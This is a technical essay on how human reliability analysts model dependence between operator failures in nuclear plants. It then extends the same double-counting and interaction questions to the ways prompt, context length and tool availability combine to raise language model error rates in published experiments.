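A serious accident usually takes more than one failure. Suppose a crew that fails to start the spare pump can still cool the reactor by opening a valve or, if that fails, by connecting another water supply. If each of the three actions has an HEP of 0.001, multiplying gives one chance in a billion that all three fail. That is implausibly low for a single crew, since operators who were confused during the first action may still be confused during the second. Risk analysts therefore raise the probability of a later failure once an earlier one has occurred. Otherwise, their software might discard the combination as too unlikely to matter.

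Most analysts do this with five formulas from THERP, in which $k$ is the second action's HEP on its own. The examples in the table come from Hamza's *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events*.

| Dependence | HEP after a failure | If k = 0.001 | If k = 0.1 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.001 | 0.100 | Routine checks of displays, well separated in time |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.051 | 0.145 | New colleagues with little confidence in each other |
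| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.144 | 0.229 | A supervisor and operators working together in normal conditions |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.501 | 0.550 | An operator checking a supervisor's work |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | Skipping a step that later steps rely on |

All five formulas have the form $a + (1-a)k$, where $a$ is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. Each moves the HEP a fraction $a$ of the way from $k$ to 1. Unless $a$ is 0, the exact value of a small $k$ hardly matters to the result. Low dependence raises an HEP of 0.001 about fiftyfold, to 0.051, and an HEP of 0.00001 to about 0.050.

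Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the fractions have no documented technical basis. The THERP handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. SPAR-H also extends the levels to whole actions, whereas THERP applied them to small steps within a task, such as turning one switch after another.

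### Stress and procedures in both calculations

Under NRC guidance, SPAR-H analysts first adjust each human error probability for performance-shaping factors, then account for dependence, and then consider a minimum value. The same stressful situation can therefore raise the probability twice, first through the performance-shaping factors and again through dependence.

SPAR-H analysts choose the level of dependence by considering whether the same crew performs both actions, whether the actions are close in time and place, and whether the crew receives new cues in between. An analyst may well also have stress in mind when deciding that two actions are related, although it isn't one of these factors. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) notes that many discussions of dependence, including THERP's, list stress, time pressure and complexity as causes. SPAR-H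 already has a multiplier for each, so the guidance tells analysts not to add dependence for these reasons unless they can explain what the multipliers don't cover.

They do accept a correction for other reasons, such as a mistaken diagnosis or a belief common throughout the organisation. The second reason could still lead to double counting, because the work processes factor in SPAR-H includes attitudes to safety. An analyst might rate work processes as poor because the organisation is complacent, then add dependence for the same complacency.

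Some methods make it easier to count the same context twice. Hamza describes IJS-HRA, a method from the Jožef Stefan Institute that uses a decision tree to set the level of dependence between two actions during an accident, based partly on ratings of stress and complexity. If the analyst has already raised both human error probabilities for stress, following the tree counts it again. The tree also calls for a higher level of dependence when the joint probability looks unjustifiably low, so the result an analyst wants can determine the dependence level used to calculate it.

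### Known and uncertain contexts

Whether shared conditions require a dependence correction depends on what the analyst knows. For example, a crew under high stress may have to perform two actions for which the plant has no written procedure. SPAR-H multiplies the HEP of each action by 50 for the missing procedure and by 2 for the stress, which raises it from 0.001 to 0.1. If nothing else links the actions, the probability that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, because the analyst already knew that conditions were bad and learns nothing new from the first failure. An analyst who adds high dependence because both actions share the stress and the missing procedure gets 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055, which is 5.5 times the correct value.

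Now suppose the analyst doesn't know the conditions. They are bad in 10% of cases, with an HEP of 0.1 for each action, and good in the rest, with an HEP of 0.001. The HEP of either action is then

$$0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.001 = 0.0109$$

and the probability that both fail is

$$0.1 \times 0.1^2 + 0.9 \times 0.001^2 \approx 0.0010$$

Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.092, the probability that the second action fails after the first has failed. The first failure is evidence about the conditions, though it does not affect the crew. It raises the probability that the conditions are bad from 10% to 92%, which raises the HEP of the second action from 0.011 to 0.092.

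| Joint probability of failure | Conditions known to be bad | Conditions unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.010 | 0.0010 |
| Zero dependence | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| Low dependence | 0.015 | 0.0007 |
| Moderate dependence | 0.023 | 0.0017 |
| High dependence | 0.055 | 0.0055 |

In the second column, ignoring dependence gives a result about one-eighth of the correct figure. Assuming high dependence still gives a result five and a half times too high. The correct figure lies between the results for low and moderate dependence.

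Both situations occur in practice. After a real incident, investigators can often find out whether the crew had a usable procedure and how much time it had. A plant's general risk model, however, covers accidents that have not happened. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016) write in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* that the HEPs in such a model are meant to be averages over crews, times of day and other conditions that may coincide with the accident. Multiplying two such averages repeats the mistake in the second column, because the same crew performs both actions. Presley and colleagues add that a complete set of PSFs would in principle account for dependence, but that every method leaves some out.

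The distinction also limits some of Whaley and Kelly's advice. They argue that if the first error was a slip by an operator who understood the situation, a later error is no more likely. This is right when the analyst knows the conditions, but otherwise a slip may be the first sign that the operator is exhausted.

THERP did provide for shared conditions. *A Dynamic Approach to Modeling Dependence Between Human Failure Events* describes how THERP distinguishes direct dependence, in which one task affects the next, from indirect dependence, in which a factor such as stress affects both. An appendix credited to Easterling gives separate equations for indirect dependence that include the shared factor, but the five commonly used formulas omit it.

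Yang and Park's attempt to estimate the fraction $a$ from data runs into the same difficulty. They used records of students starting up a simulated reactor. With $c$ for the failure rate on a second step among those who failed the first, rearranging THERP's formula gives

$$a = \frac{c - k}{1 - k}$$

For steps 4.1 and 8.4, Yang and Park put $c$ at 0.53 and $k$ at 0.001, SPAR-H's nominal HEP for an action. The result is 53%, slightly above high dependence. But a third of the students failed step 8.4, so it was much harder for them than 0.001 implies. Setting $k$ to one third would reduce the estimate to 30%, which is probably too low because the one third already includes any failures caused by the earlier error. Yang and Park chose an outside figure for this reason, but with that figure the difficulty of the step is counted as dependence.

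Even a correct $k$ would not establish why the failures are linked, because a weak student is likely to fail both steps without either failure causing the other. The samples are also tiny: two students failed both 4.1 and 8.4, and an estimate of 100% for another pair comes from a single student. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary and are collecting more data.

### Causes that run from one action to the next

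A failure can also make the next one more likely by changing what the crew believes or the conditions it works in. A wrong diagnosis is the clearest case. A crew that misidentifies the faulty pump will probably start the wrong spare, even if it is calm and has a good procedure. No PSF rating for the second action covers this, so a high or complete level of dependence between the two actions may be justified.

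Whaley and Kelly trace most dependence between whole actions to the operators' mistaken picture of the plant, which persists until new information corrects it. They illustrate this with an incident at a shut-down reactor. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators stopped the leak within 17 minutes, after about 2,000 gallons of cooling water had drained away. The NRC then estimated how likely such an event was to end in core damage. In the most important combination of failures, the operators did not recognise the leak before cooling was lost, and then did not start emergency injection in the 70 minutes that remained.

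Whaley and Kelly assign zero dependence to this pair because they expect alarms to prompt a rethink. As the water level fell, the cooling pumps would begin to malfunction and set off alarms, forcing even a crew that had disbelieved its level gauges to reconsider. This reasoning accounts for the persistent wrong diagnosis, but not for a shared condition that the analyst had missed, such as poor training for leaks during shutdown, which could make both errors more likely despite the alarms.

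The same reservation applies to a success between two failures, which analysts often treat as breaking dependence. The success may well show that the crew has corrected its diagnosis. But in the example with unknown conditions, a success after the first failure lowers the HEP of a third action only from 0.092 to 0.091. Crews succeed 90% of the time even in bad conditions, so one success is weak evidence that conditions are good.

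Stress that results from the first failure is another direct effect, but the ordinary PSF rating can account for it. Suppose a calm crew fails an action, becomes highly stressed, and must then perform another action with a nominal HEP of 0.001. Rating the crew's stress as high raises the HEP to 0.002. If the analyst also adds low dependence because of the stress, the HEP becomes 0.052, about 26 times as high.

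The NRC's companion to IDHEAS-ECA, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021), takes this approach. The analyst identifies how the first failure changes the second action, then recalculates the second HEP with those changes. The failure might leave less time, put a tool out of use, fill a room with smoke or reinforce a wrong belief. Kichline, Xing and Chang warn analysts not to count conditions that would have existed even if the first action had succeeded.

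That warning prevents the double count in the known context. In the uncertain context, it excludes the evidence that made 0.092 the right answer, because the bad conditions existed all along. Kichline and colleagues make one exception. The analyst sets the second HEP to 1 if both actions use the same procedure, a fault in that procedure likely caused the first failure, and the crew has no chance to recover in between. This exception is also a case of shared context, because the procedure was faulty before either action.

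### Stress that lingers

Stress can carry over from one action to the next even when the first action succeeds. *A Dynamic Approach* proposes that PSFs have "lag", a delay before they take effect, and "linger", an effect that continues after its cause has gone. Its model drops direct dependence and links actions only through PSFs. Ahn, Heo and colleagues, in *Dynamic Approach to Dependency Analysis in Human Reliability Analysis*, take a similar approach to a steam generator tube rupture, letting a PSF act on a whole set of actions. Neither proposal needs THERP's dependence levels to carry stress forward, which removes one source of double counting. But a wrong diagnosis is difficult to represent as a lingering PSF, because it may make one later action almost certain to fail and leave another unaffected.

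Park, Kim and Boring (2019), in *Identification of Performance Shaping Factor Lag and Linger Effects*, tried to quantify lingering stress. They assumed, based on studies of stress hormones, that stress takes 60 minutes to peak and 180 minutes to fade after a task ends. They compared the resulting multipliers with errors by licensed crews in two simulator scenarios and found that the errors occurred when the lingering model gave a higher multiplier than the ordinary one.

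This evidence is weak. The errors occurred during minor tasks that followed the important ones. The ordinary model applies no stress multiplier to such tasks, while any lingering effect must add one, so the comparison would favour lingering stress whatever caused the errors. The researchers chose two of the 36 scenarios because few contained errors, and a fair test would also include stressful moments when crews made no errors.

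Their formula can also count stress twice, because it multiplies the stress remaining from one task by the stress of the next. At one moment in the broken-tube scenario, 2.48 from the first task and 1.34 from the second give 3.34. If the second task's rating describes the crew's total stress at that point, it already includes what is left over from the first. Multiplying is right only if each rating covers just the new stress, and SPAR-H's levels do not specify whether it does. The researchers cap the total at 5, SPAR-H's multiplier for extreme stress, which limits how much double counting can raise it.

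### A Bayesian network for a station blackout

The invented example with uncertain conditions is a small Bayesian network in which one condition affects two actions. Cheng and colleagues develop this idea into a method for real accident sequences and distinguish three relations between actions. In sequential dependence, the outcome of one action only determines whether the crew has to attempt another. In static causal dependence, a shared condition affects both actions. In dynamic causal dependence, failure of the first action changes a condition, such as stress, that affects the second.

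Their case is a station blackout, in which a plant loses all its AC power. About ten minutes later, three operators go to open steam relief valves by hand so that the reactor can cool. They must follow the correct procedure and then operate the right valves. Stress and team effectiveness affect both steps, and a questionnaire gave probabilities of 0.333 that stress was at a bad level and 0.438 that teamwork was. The network also needs the probability that the operators miscommunicate while following the procedure:

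| | Stress normal | Stress bad |
|---|---|---|
| Teamwork normal | 0.0002 | 0.0269 |
| Teamwork bad | 0.0088 | 0.0353 |

The operators reach the valve step only if the procedure step has succeeded, so Cheng and colleagues enter successful communication as evidence. This evidence makes bad conditions slightly less likely, which lowers the probability of operating the wrong component by about 2%, from 0.0004566 to 0.0004468.

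Even this small drop is too large. Bayes' theorem divides by the probability of the evidence, which is 0.987 in the table, but Cheng and colleagues divide by 1 on the grounds that the success has been observed. The next table gives their figures, the corrected figures, and the result of the same calculation if communication fails.

| Probability of a bad level | Before | After success, as published | After success, corrected | After failure |
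|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teamwork | 0.438 | 0.430 | 0.436 | 0.60 |
| Stress | 0.333 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.79 |

The correction lowers the HEP for the valve step by roughly 1%. Successful communication was almost certain anyway, so it provides little evidence about the crew. A failure would provide far more because it is rare, but the case study does not include one.

The published table is enough to work out a simple case in which the crew has to pass on a second message under the same conditions. The probability of miscommunication is 0.013 for either message, but if the first goes wrong, the probability for the second rises to 0.026. Low dependence in THERP would raise it to 0.062. On these numbers, uncertainty about stress and teamwork justifies less dependence than THERP's lowest level above zero. An analyst who assigned moderate or high dependence would need another reason, such as a misunderstanding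 that carried over from the first message.

The method improves on THERP's levels because it adjusts the second HEP only when the analyst is unsure about stress or teamwork. The same calculation therefore handles both cases in the invented example, and a reviewer can trace the source of the adjustment. But the method covers only the conditions in the network, and its result can be no better than the questionnaire and probability tables it relies on. Cheng and colleagues leave the demonstration of dynamic dependence, including stress caused by an earlier failure, to a separate paper.

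### Minimum joint HEPs

Even when analysts treat dependence carefully, they can arrive at joint HEPs that are too low to be believable. For example, if three actions each have an HEP of 0.001 and dependence is low throughout, the probability that all three fail is 0.001 × 0.051 × 0.051, or about 2.6 in a million. Presley and colleagues recount that NRC guidance on good practice suggested that the joint HEP for a sequence should not fall below about one in 100,000 unless the analyst could justify a lower value. The reason given was that unusual events, even a heart attack, could defeat several actions at once. Presley and colleagues think the figure may have been meant to prompt a second look, but many analysts have treated it as an absolute limit. Later guidance sometimes lowered it to one in a million, but neither number has a particular technical basis.

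A floor of this kind keeps the software from discarding possibly important combinations because their values are small. It protects reviewers against analysts who assumed independence without good reason or split an action into so many steps that its HEP became tiny. It also allows for influences outside the model, such as a poor safety culture or a series of distractions.

But the floor can count one cause twice. Presley and colleagues consider two combinations of failures that follow the same initial fault and differ only in the third error. Raising the probability of each combination to 0.00001 makes their combined contribution 0.00002. If the floor represents a heart attack that would cause either combination, the correct total is 0.00001, because both combinations include the same heart attack. A large risk model can contain many such combinations, each with its own copy of the floor.

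The floor also gives two sequences the same joint HEP if both were below it, even when the crew has five chances to recover in one and three in the other. Managers who use the ranking to plan training may then spend training time on the wrong accident.

The deeper objection to a floor is that it doesn't identify what is missing from the analysis, so it gives a plant nothing to act on. Nobody can tell from a joint HEP of 0.00001 whether the concern is illness, bad procedures or poor command of the crew. Presley and colleagues cite a review of 35 events at nuclear plants, most of which involved between six and twelve small failures. The common ones included weak command and control, inadequate maintenance and known faults that nobody had corrected, all of which a plant can act on.

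Removing the floor would not reveal these causes either, and the lower risk estimate would be no better justified. If analysts could estimate how often a particular cause disables a whole crew, which nobody has done for safety culture, they could enter that cause in the model once, as a single event that makes every action fail. This would keep the joint HEP from falling below the probability of the cause, without repeating the cause in every combination.

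Presley and colleagues recommend a compromise. Analysts first calculate the risk with their best treatment of dependence and no minimum, then repeat the calculation with a minimum to see whether it would change the decision. If it would, they identify the sequences responsible and write out how each accident would unfold, including the alarms, shift changes and outside experts that might interrupt a chain of errors.

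## Prompt, context and tool conditions in language model experiments

A language model's error rate depends on how developers word the prompt, how much text the model has to read and which tools, such as a calculator or a search engine, it can call. These condition factors are the counterparts of PSFs. A developer who measures a multiplier for each one and then multiplies them together may count the same effect twice, as an HRA analyst can with PSFs.

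The definitions of prompt, context and tool conditions overlap. A model receives its input as one stream of text, called its context, which includes descriptions of the available tools. Giving a model 50 more tools therefore changes the prompt, lengthens the context and changes what the model can do, so this one change fits under all three conditions.

### Tools make the context longer

*Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) reports that prompts grow roughly in proportion to the number of enabled tools, and that failed tool calls lengthen them further. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a PayPal system whose tool descriptions total 140,200 tokens (words or pieces of words). If all were loaded, they would fill 70% of the model's context before a user had asked anything. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*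 (2026) notes that tool outputs must then share the remaining space with the user's input and the model's reasoning.

*LongFuncEval* (2025) found that performance dropped by 7% to 85% as the number of tools grew, by 7% to 91% as tool outputs got longer, and by 13% to 40% as conversations got longer. All three changes lengthen the context. If long contexts cause errors by themselves, a multiplier based on any of these drops already includes some of that effect, and a developer who used all three multipliers could count it three times.

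An equal-length control separates the effects. Suppose a model errs on 2% of questions with a short prompt, on 3% when the developer adds neutral text, and on 6% when tool descriptions of the same length replace that text. Then

$$\frac{6}{2} = \frac{3}{2} \times \frac{6}{3}$$

Tools multiply the error rate by 3, with a factor of 1.5 from length and a factor of 2 from the tools themselves. Multiplying by the effect of length again would count it twice and give an error rate of 9% instead of 6%.

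Choosing the neutral text is hard. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question about them. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the problem exactly in 970 of 1,000 cases, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the padding was blank space, and when a mask hid the padding from the model but kept the other words the same distance apart. Du and colleagues concluded that length alone harms performance.

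Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this for retrieval tasks. Liu hid a sentence giving a four-digit "secret code" in a long text and asked small models for the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy stayed at 96% or higher when the sentence was surrounded by 32,000 tokens of random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence. When the surrounding text was instead similar sentences about codes, some of which contradicted the right one, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths from 8,000 tokens up. Masking the neutral text instead of showing it cut accuracy to about half. Liu attributes this to the long gaps that masking leaves between word positions, which models never encounter in training.

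Liu also tested the same model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with 4,096 tokens of input.

| Padding | Error rate | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.9% | 1.00 |
| Neutral text | 42.5% | 1.04 |
| Neutral text, masked | 46.1% | 1.13 |
| Blank space | 64.0% | 1.56 |

Although the three padded inputs are equally long, a developer could report almost any "length multiplier" between 1.04 and 1.56. The effect also varies with the model and the task. In tests by Du and colleagues, adding 30,000 blank tokens lowered Claude 3.5's MMLU score by 67.6 points and GPT-4o's by 1.0 point, but raised Gemini's score on school mathematics by 6.2 points.

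Length and content can change together within an experiment. Because Liu drew the competing sentences at random, the average number that contradicted the right code rose from 0.8 in contexts of 512 tokens to 50.5 in contexts of 32,768 tokens. Anyone who recorded only length would have attributed the effect of these contradictions to length. Long tool catalogues may cause the same problem, since they are more likely to contain several tools that resemble the right one.

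Other controls also suggest that length often matters less than content. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), models handled many items in one prompt, and more than doubling the length of each item while keeping the number of items constant barely changed the success rate. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) tested several kinds of padding and found that some models did much worse with English text in particular.

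Experiments on tools seldom control for added text. In *HumanMCP* (2026), three models each lost 9 to 10 points when the number of tools rose from 10 to 100, but the prompt grew along with the number of choices. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) did control for added text in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They added a note to each tool description stating how much authority the tool carries, such as permission to change a whole database, and compared these notes with notes of the same format and length about response times. The notes about authority reduced the premature use of overly powerful tools by up to 19.3 points, but the notes about response times did not.

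### One unnecessary tool

A tool can cause errors even when it adds little text. For *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 pairs of questions on ten subjects. One question in each pair needs a tool (for example, "What is the current weather in Paris?"). The other is on the same subject, but a model can answer it without a tool (for example, "Which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather?").

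Six models answered the questions under four conditions. In one, the question needed the tool, which was available. In the other three, the question did not need the tool, which was absent, available, or available after the model had already used it in the same conversation. The table gives the error rates, and its last column is the error rate with an unnecessary tool divided by the rate without it.

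| Model | Tool needed | No tool | Unnecessary tool | Unnecessary tool, used earlier | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 21.2% | 0.6% | 76.6% | 61.0% | 128 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.4% | 0.4% | 40.6% | 44.0% | 102 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 0.2% | 34.4% | 36.8% | 172 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15.4% | 4.2% | 5.4% | 5.6% | 1.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 14.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0 |
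| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 5.2% | 62.0% | 34.8% | 12 |

Over all six models, the unnecessary tool raised the error rate from 1.8% to 36.5%. This is a multiplier of 20, but no individual model had a multiplier close to that. The individual multipliers are also unstable. Gemini 2.5 Pro made only one error in 500 questions without the tool, and a second would have halved its multiplier from 172 to 86. Measuring the effect on a different scale would not make it consistent across models, because the tool greatly increased errors in some models and did not increase them in others.

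Pointless tool calls did not cause most of the Gemini failures, since Flash-Lite called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. In one example, it correctly named the anemometer without a tool, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Prompt length is also an unlikely cause, because Flash-Lite's error rate fell from 76.6% to 35.6% when Paturi and colleagues lengthened the prompt with an instruction that tools are optional and do not limit what the model may answer.

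Paturi and colleagues never tested earlier tool use with the tool no longer available, so the design cannot estimate how earlier use and availability interact. It can only set limits. With $x$ for the missing error rate, the interaction for Llama on the probability scale is

$$34.8 - 62.0 - x + 5.2 = -22.0 - x$$

percentage points. Since $x$ cannot be negative, earlier use must reduce the harm from availability by at least 22 points, sampling error aside. On the logarithmic scale even the direction is unknown: the interaction is positive if $x$ is below 2.9% and negative if it is above. Earlier use also adds a question, a tool call, a result and an answer to the conversation, and no padded conversation controls for that extra text.

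A small change in the total error rate can hide many changes to individual answers. Earlier tool use raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rate by only 3.4 points compared with just making the tool available. Among the questions the model had answered correctly without the tool, however, earlier use changed 81 answers from right to wrong and 64 from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be random, because each model answered each question only once per condition.

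### Fewer slips in arithmetic, more gaps in logic

Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, gave seven models 1,000 competition mathematics problems with and without a code interpreter, a tool that runs programs the model writes. They chose problems for which programming is helpful but not sufficient. With the interpreter, the average error rate fell from 62.2% to 56.7%, a multiplier of 0.91. The multiplier for individual models ranged from 0.65 for o4-mini to 1.02 for GPT-4.1-mini.

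They then had another model, GPT-5, look for faults in solutions whose final answers were correct. With the interpreter, arithmetic errors became less common, but logical gaps, unsupported assumptions and invalid strategies increased in nearly all models. A typical fault was checking many cases with a program and treating the pattern as a proof.

A single multiplier for the effect of a tool can hide opposite effects on different types of error. Suppose, hypothetically, that without the tool 20% of solutions contain an arithmetic slip, 10% contain a gap in logic, and none contain both. With the tool, 5% contain an arithmetic slip and 22% contain a gap in logic, again with no overlap. The overall error rate falls from 30% to 27%, a multiplier of 0.9, but the multiplier is 0.25 for arithmetic slips and 2.2 for gaps in logic.

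The problem gets worse when another condition is added. If a long context doubles the gaps in logic and leaves arithmetic alone, it raises the error rate without the tool from 30% to 40%, a multiplier of 1.33. Multiplying the two overall figures predicts an error rate of 30% × 0.9 × 1.33 = 36% for a long context with the tool. The true rate is 49%, made up of 5% arithmetic errors and 44% gaps in logic. The multipliers are exactly right for each type of error separately, and the apparent interaction comes entirely from adding the types together.

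Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also found that reasoning tended to be worse in solutions with more tool calls. They compare this to a dose effect, but the models decided how often to call the tool. Harder problems probably prompt both more calls and weaker reasoning, so in HRA terms the number of calls co-varies with difficulty. Each call also lengthens the context. Only an experiment that fixed the number of calls would separate its effect from that of difficulty.

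### Two crossed experiments that favour different rules

*Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates for every combination of two conditions. Three models solved school mathematics problems, with or without distracting text, either by reasoning in words or as agents with a calculator. The next table shows results for the distractors that most harmed plain reasoning, which introduce people or things similar to those in the problem. The reported error counts imply 500 problems per cell.

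| Model | Neither | Distractors only | Calculator only | Both | Adding | Multiplying odds | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9.0% | 18.6% | 48.8% | 52.0% | 58.4% | 68.8% | 100.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.0% | 10.6% | 22.4% | 26.2% | 27.0% | 34.9% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.8% | 10.8% | 24.6% | 23.4% | 28.6% | 35.1% | 39.1% |

All three models did worse with the calculator than without it. When both conditions were combined, all three did slightly better than adding the separate effects predicts. Multiplying the effects predicts much worse performance than the models showed, and it gives an impossible result for Qwen3-4B.

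Paturi and colleagues repeated the test of earlier tool use with their added instruction, which gives a second set of cells. The unnecessary tool is available in every cell, and each again has 500 questions.

| Model | Neither | Earlier use only | Instruction only | Both | Adding | Multiplying odds | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.0% | 34.8% | 16.4% | 8.8% | −10.8% | 6.0% | 9.2% |
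| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 76.6% | 61.0% | 35.6% | 27.8% | 20.0% | 20.9% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6% | 44.0% | 6.2% | 14.4% | 9.6% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.4% | 36.8% | 6.6% | 11.2% | 9.0% | 7.3% | 7.1% |

Here, adding the effects predicts a negative error rate for Llama, which is impossible, while multiplying them is almost exactly right for Llama and Flash-Lite. For Flash and Pro, every rule predicts too few errors. Earlier tool use barely changed Flash's error rate without the instruction but more than doubled it with the instruction, so the instruction was less effective after a tool call.

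The next table gives the size of each interaction with a 95% interval. On the probability scale, 0 means no interaction. The logarithmic column gives the observed error rate divided by the rate predicted by multiplying the factors' separate effects, and the odds column gives the same ratio for odds. In both columns, 1 means no interaction.

| Model and conditions | Probability (points) | Logarithmic (ratio) | Odds (ratio) |
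|---|---|---|---|
| **Calculator and distractors** | | | |
| Qwen3-4B | −6.4 (−13.9 to 1.1) | 0.52 (0.36 to 0.74) | 0.49 (0.31 to 0.77) |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.8 (−7.1 to 5.5) | 0.66 (0.41 to 1.07) | 0.66 (0.38 to 1.15) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −5.2 (−11.5 to 1.1) | 0.60 (0.38 to 0.95) | 0.56 (0.33 to 0.96) |
| **Earlier use and instruction** | | | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.6 (12.4 to 26.8) | 0.96 (0.66 to 1.39) | 1.50 (0.94 to 2.40) |
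| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 7.8 (−0.3 to 15.9) | 0.98 (0.80 to 1.20) | 1.46 (0.99 to 2.14) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8 (−2.4 to 12.0) | 2.14 (1.40 to 3.29) | 2.21 (1.33 to 3.68) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 (−4.7 to 9.1) | 1.59 (1.02 to 2.47) | 1.61 (0.96 to 2.70) |

These intervals treat the four cells as independent samples. Each model answered the same questions in every cell, so a question-by-question analysis would probably give narrower intervals. Even with the current intervals, Qwen3-4B's result is compatible with adding the effects but not with multiplying them, while Llama's is compatible with multiplying but not with adding.

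Some interactions do not depend on the scale. When Zhang and colleagues added hedging words such as "reportedly", Qwen3-4B's error rate rose from 9.0% to 16.4% without the calculator but fell from 48.8% to 42.6% with it. The fall is barely larger than chance would explain, but the two changes differ by 13.6 points, with an interval of 6.2 to 21.0. A multiplier for hedging would have to be above one without the calculator and below one with it.

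Giving a model a calculator changes several conditions at once. Averaged over all versions of the problems, Qwen3-4B scored 85.4% with plain reasoning, 84.8% with a prompt in the style of tool calling but no tool, 30.6% with a dummy calculator that returned nothing useful, and 52.1% with a working one. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 54-point drop to the tool-calling procedure and the 21-point recovery to real computation. However, some of the drop may reflect the model's reliance on a broken tool. Under either interpretation, the score was 33 points lower with the working calculator than with plain reasoning.

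### Output format, persona and urgency

Variations in prompt wording have been easier to test in every combination because they need no tools. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) gave five OpenAI models 164 programming problems under each of the 27 combinations of three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency.

The largest interaction Jadhav and colleagues report concerns GPT-4o-mini, which solved 73.8% of the problems with a bare prompt. Adding the separate effects of JSON (a structured data format), an expert persona and moderate urgency predicts 85.4%, but the model solved only 73.2% under all three. They call this 12.2-point gap a degradation, though the model solved just one problem fewer than with the bare prompt. JSON and urgency had each helped on their own, but those gains disappeared when all three conditions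 were combined.

The choice of scale makes little difference to this result. Combining the error rates for each condition alone, calculated from their predictions, gives an expected error rate of 14.6% by adding, 15.2% by multiplying odds and 15.3% by multiplying probabilities. The actual rate was 26.8%.

Sampling error is a bigger concern. With $Y$ for a pass rate, the interaction is

$$I = Y_{\text{all three}} - Y_{\text{JSON}} - Y_{\text{persona}} - Y_{\text{urgency}} + 2Y_{\text{bare}}$$

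The formula for the interaction uses the bare-prompt score twice, so if that score were three points too low by chance, the interaction would look six points worse. Treating the pass rates as independent gives the interaction an interval of about ±19 points. Using the same problems throughout narrows the interval, but Jadhav and colleagues test pairs of prompts, not the interaction itself. For GPT-4o-mini, all eight combinations of three constraints scored below their predictions, which is weaker evidence of an interaction than it seems because every prediction uses the same bare-prompt score. The formula also includes any interactions between pairs of constraints, although Jadhav and colleagues call the result a three-way interaction.

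For two newer models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, the average interaction was close to zero (+1.3 and +1.7 points). Combining more instructions also lengthens the prompt, which Jadhav and colleagues acknowledge as a confound.

Several other crossed experiments found little or no interaction, or an unexpected one. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) examined how much a model's scores for texts shift when the rating scale changes. Scale design's interaction with prompting strategy accounted for at most 0.3% of the variation in these shifts, compared with 3% to 4% for its interaction with the model and about 16% for its interaction with the task.

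In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), expanding the catalogue to 128 tools lowered accuracy by an average of 2.3 points when models called tools in JSON, but raised it by 5.5 points when they called tools by writing programs. Each condition had 31 tasks, so a single task changes a model's accuracy by more than three points, and the test could have missed a substantial effect.

*ToolMATH* (2026) varies both the number of tools in the catalogue and whether the tool a problem needs is among them. Going from 10 tools to 50 lengthened the context, but GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on two-step problems stayed at 90% when the needed tool was present. When it was missing, accuracy rose from 73% to 85%, perhaps because a larger catalogue contains more substitutes.

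### When the scoring is sensitive to the prompt

Some of these effects may come from how researchers score answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Common scoring methods compare the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answer options, or search its reply for an exact pattern. Either method can mark a correct answer wrong if the model words it unexpectedly.

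The accuracy of the model Gemma-2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues give the range under this scoring as 17 points, which is impossible with a standard deviation that small and is probably a misprint for 1.7.) Model rankings also became much more stable. On a mathematics benchmark whose scoring program recognises equivalent expressions, conventional scoring was already stable.

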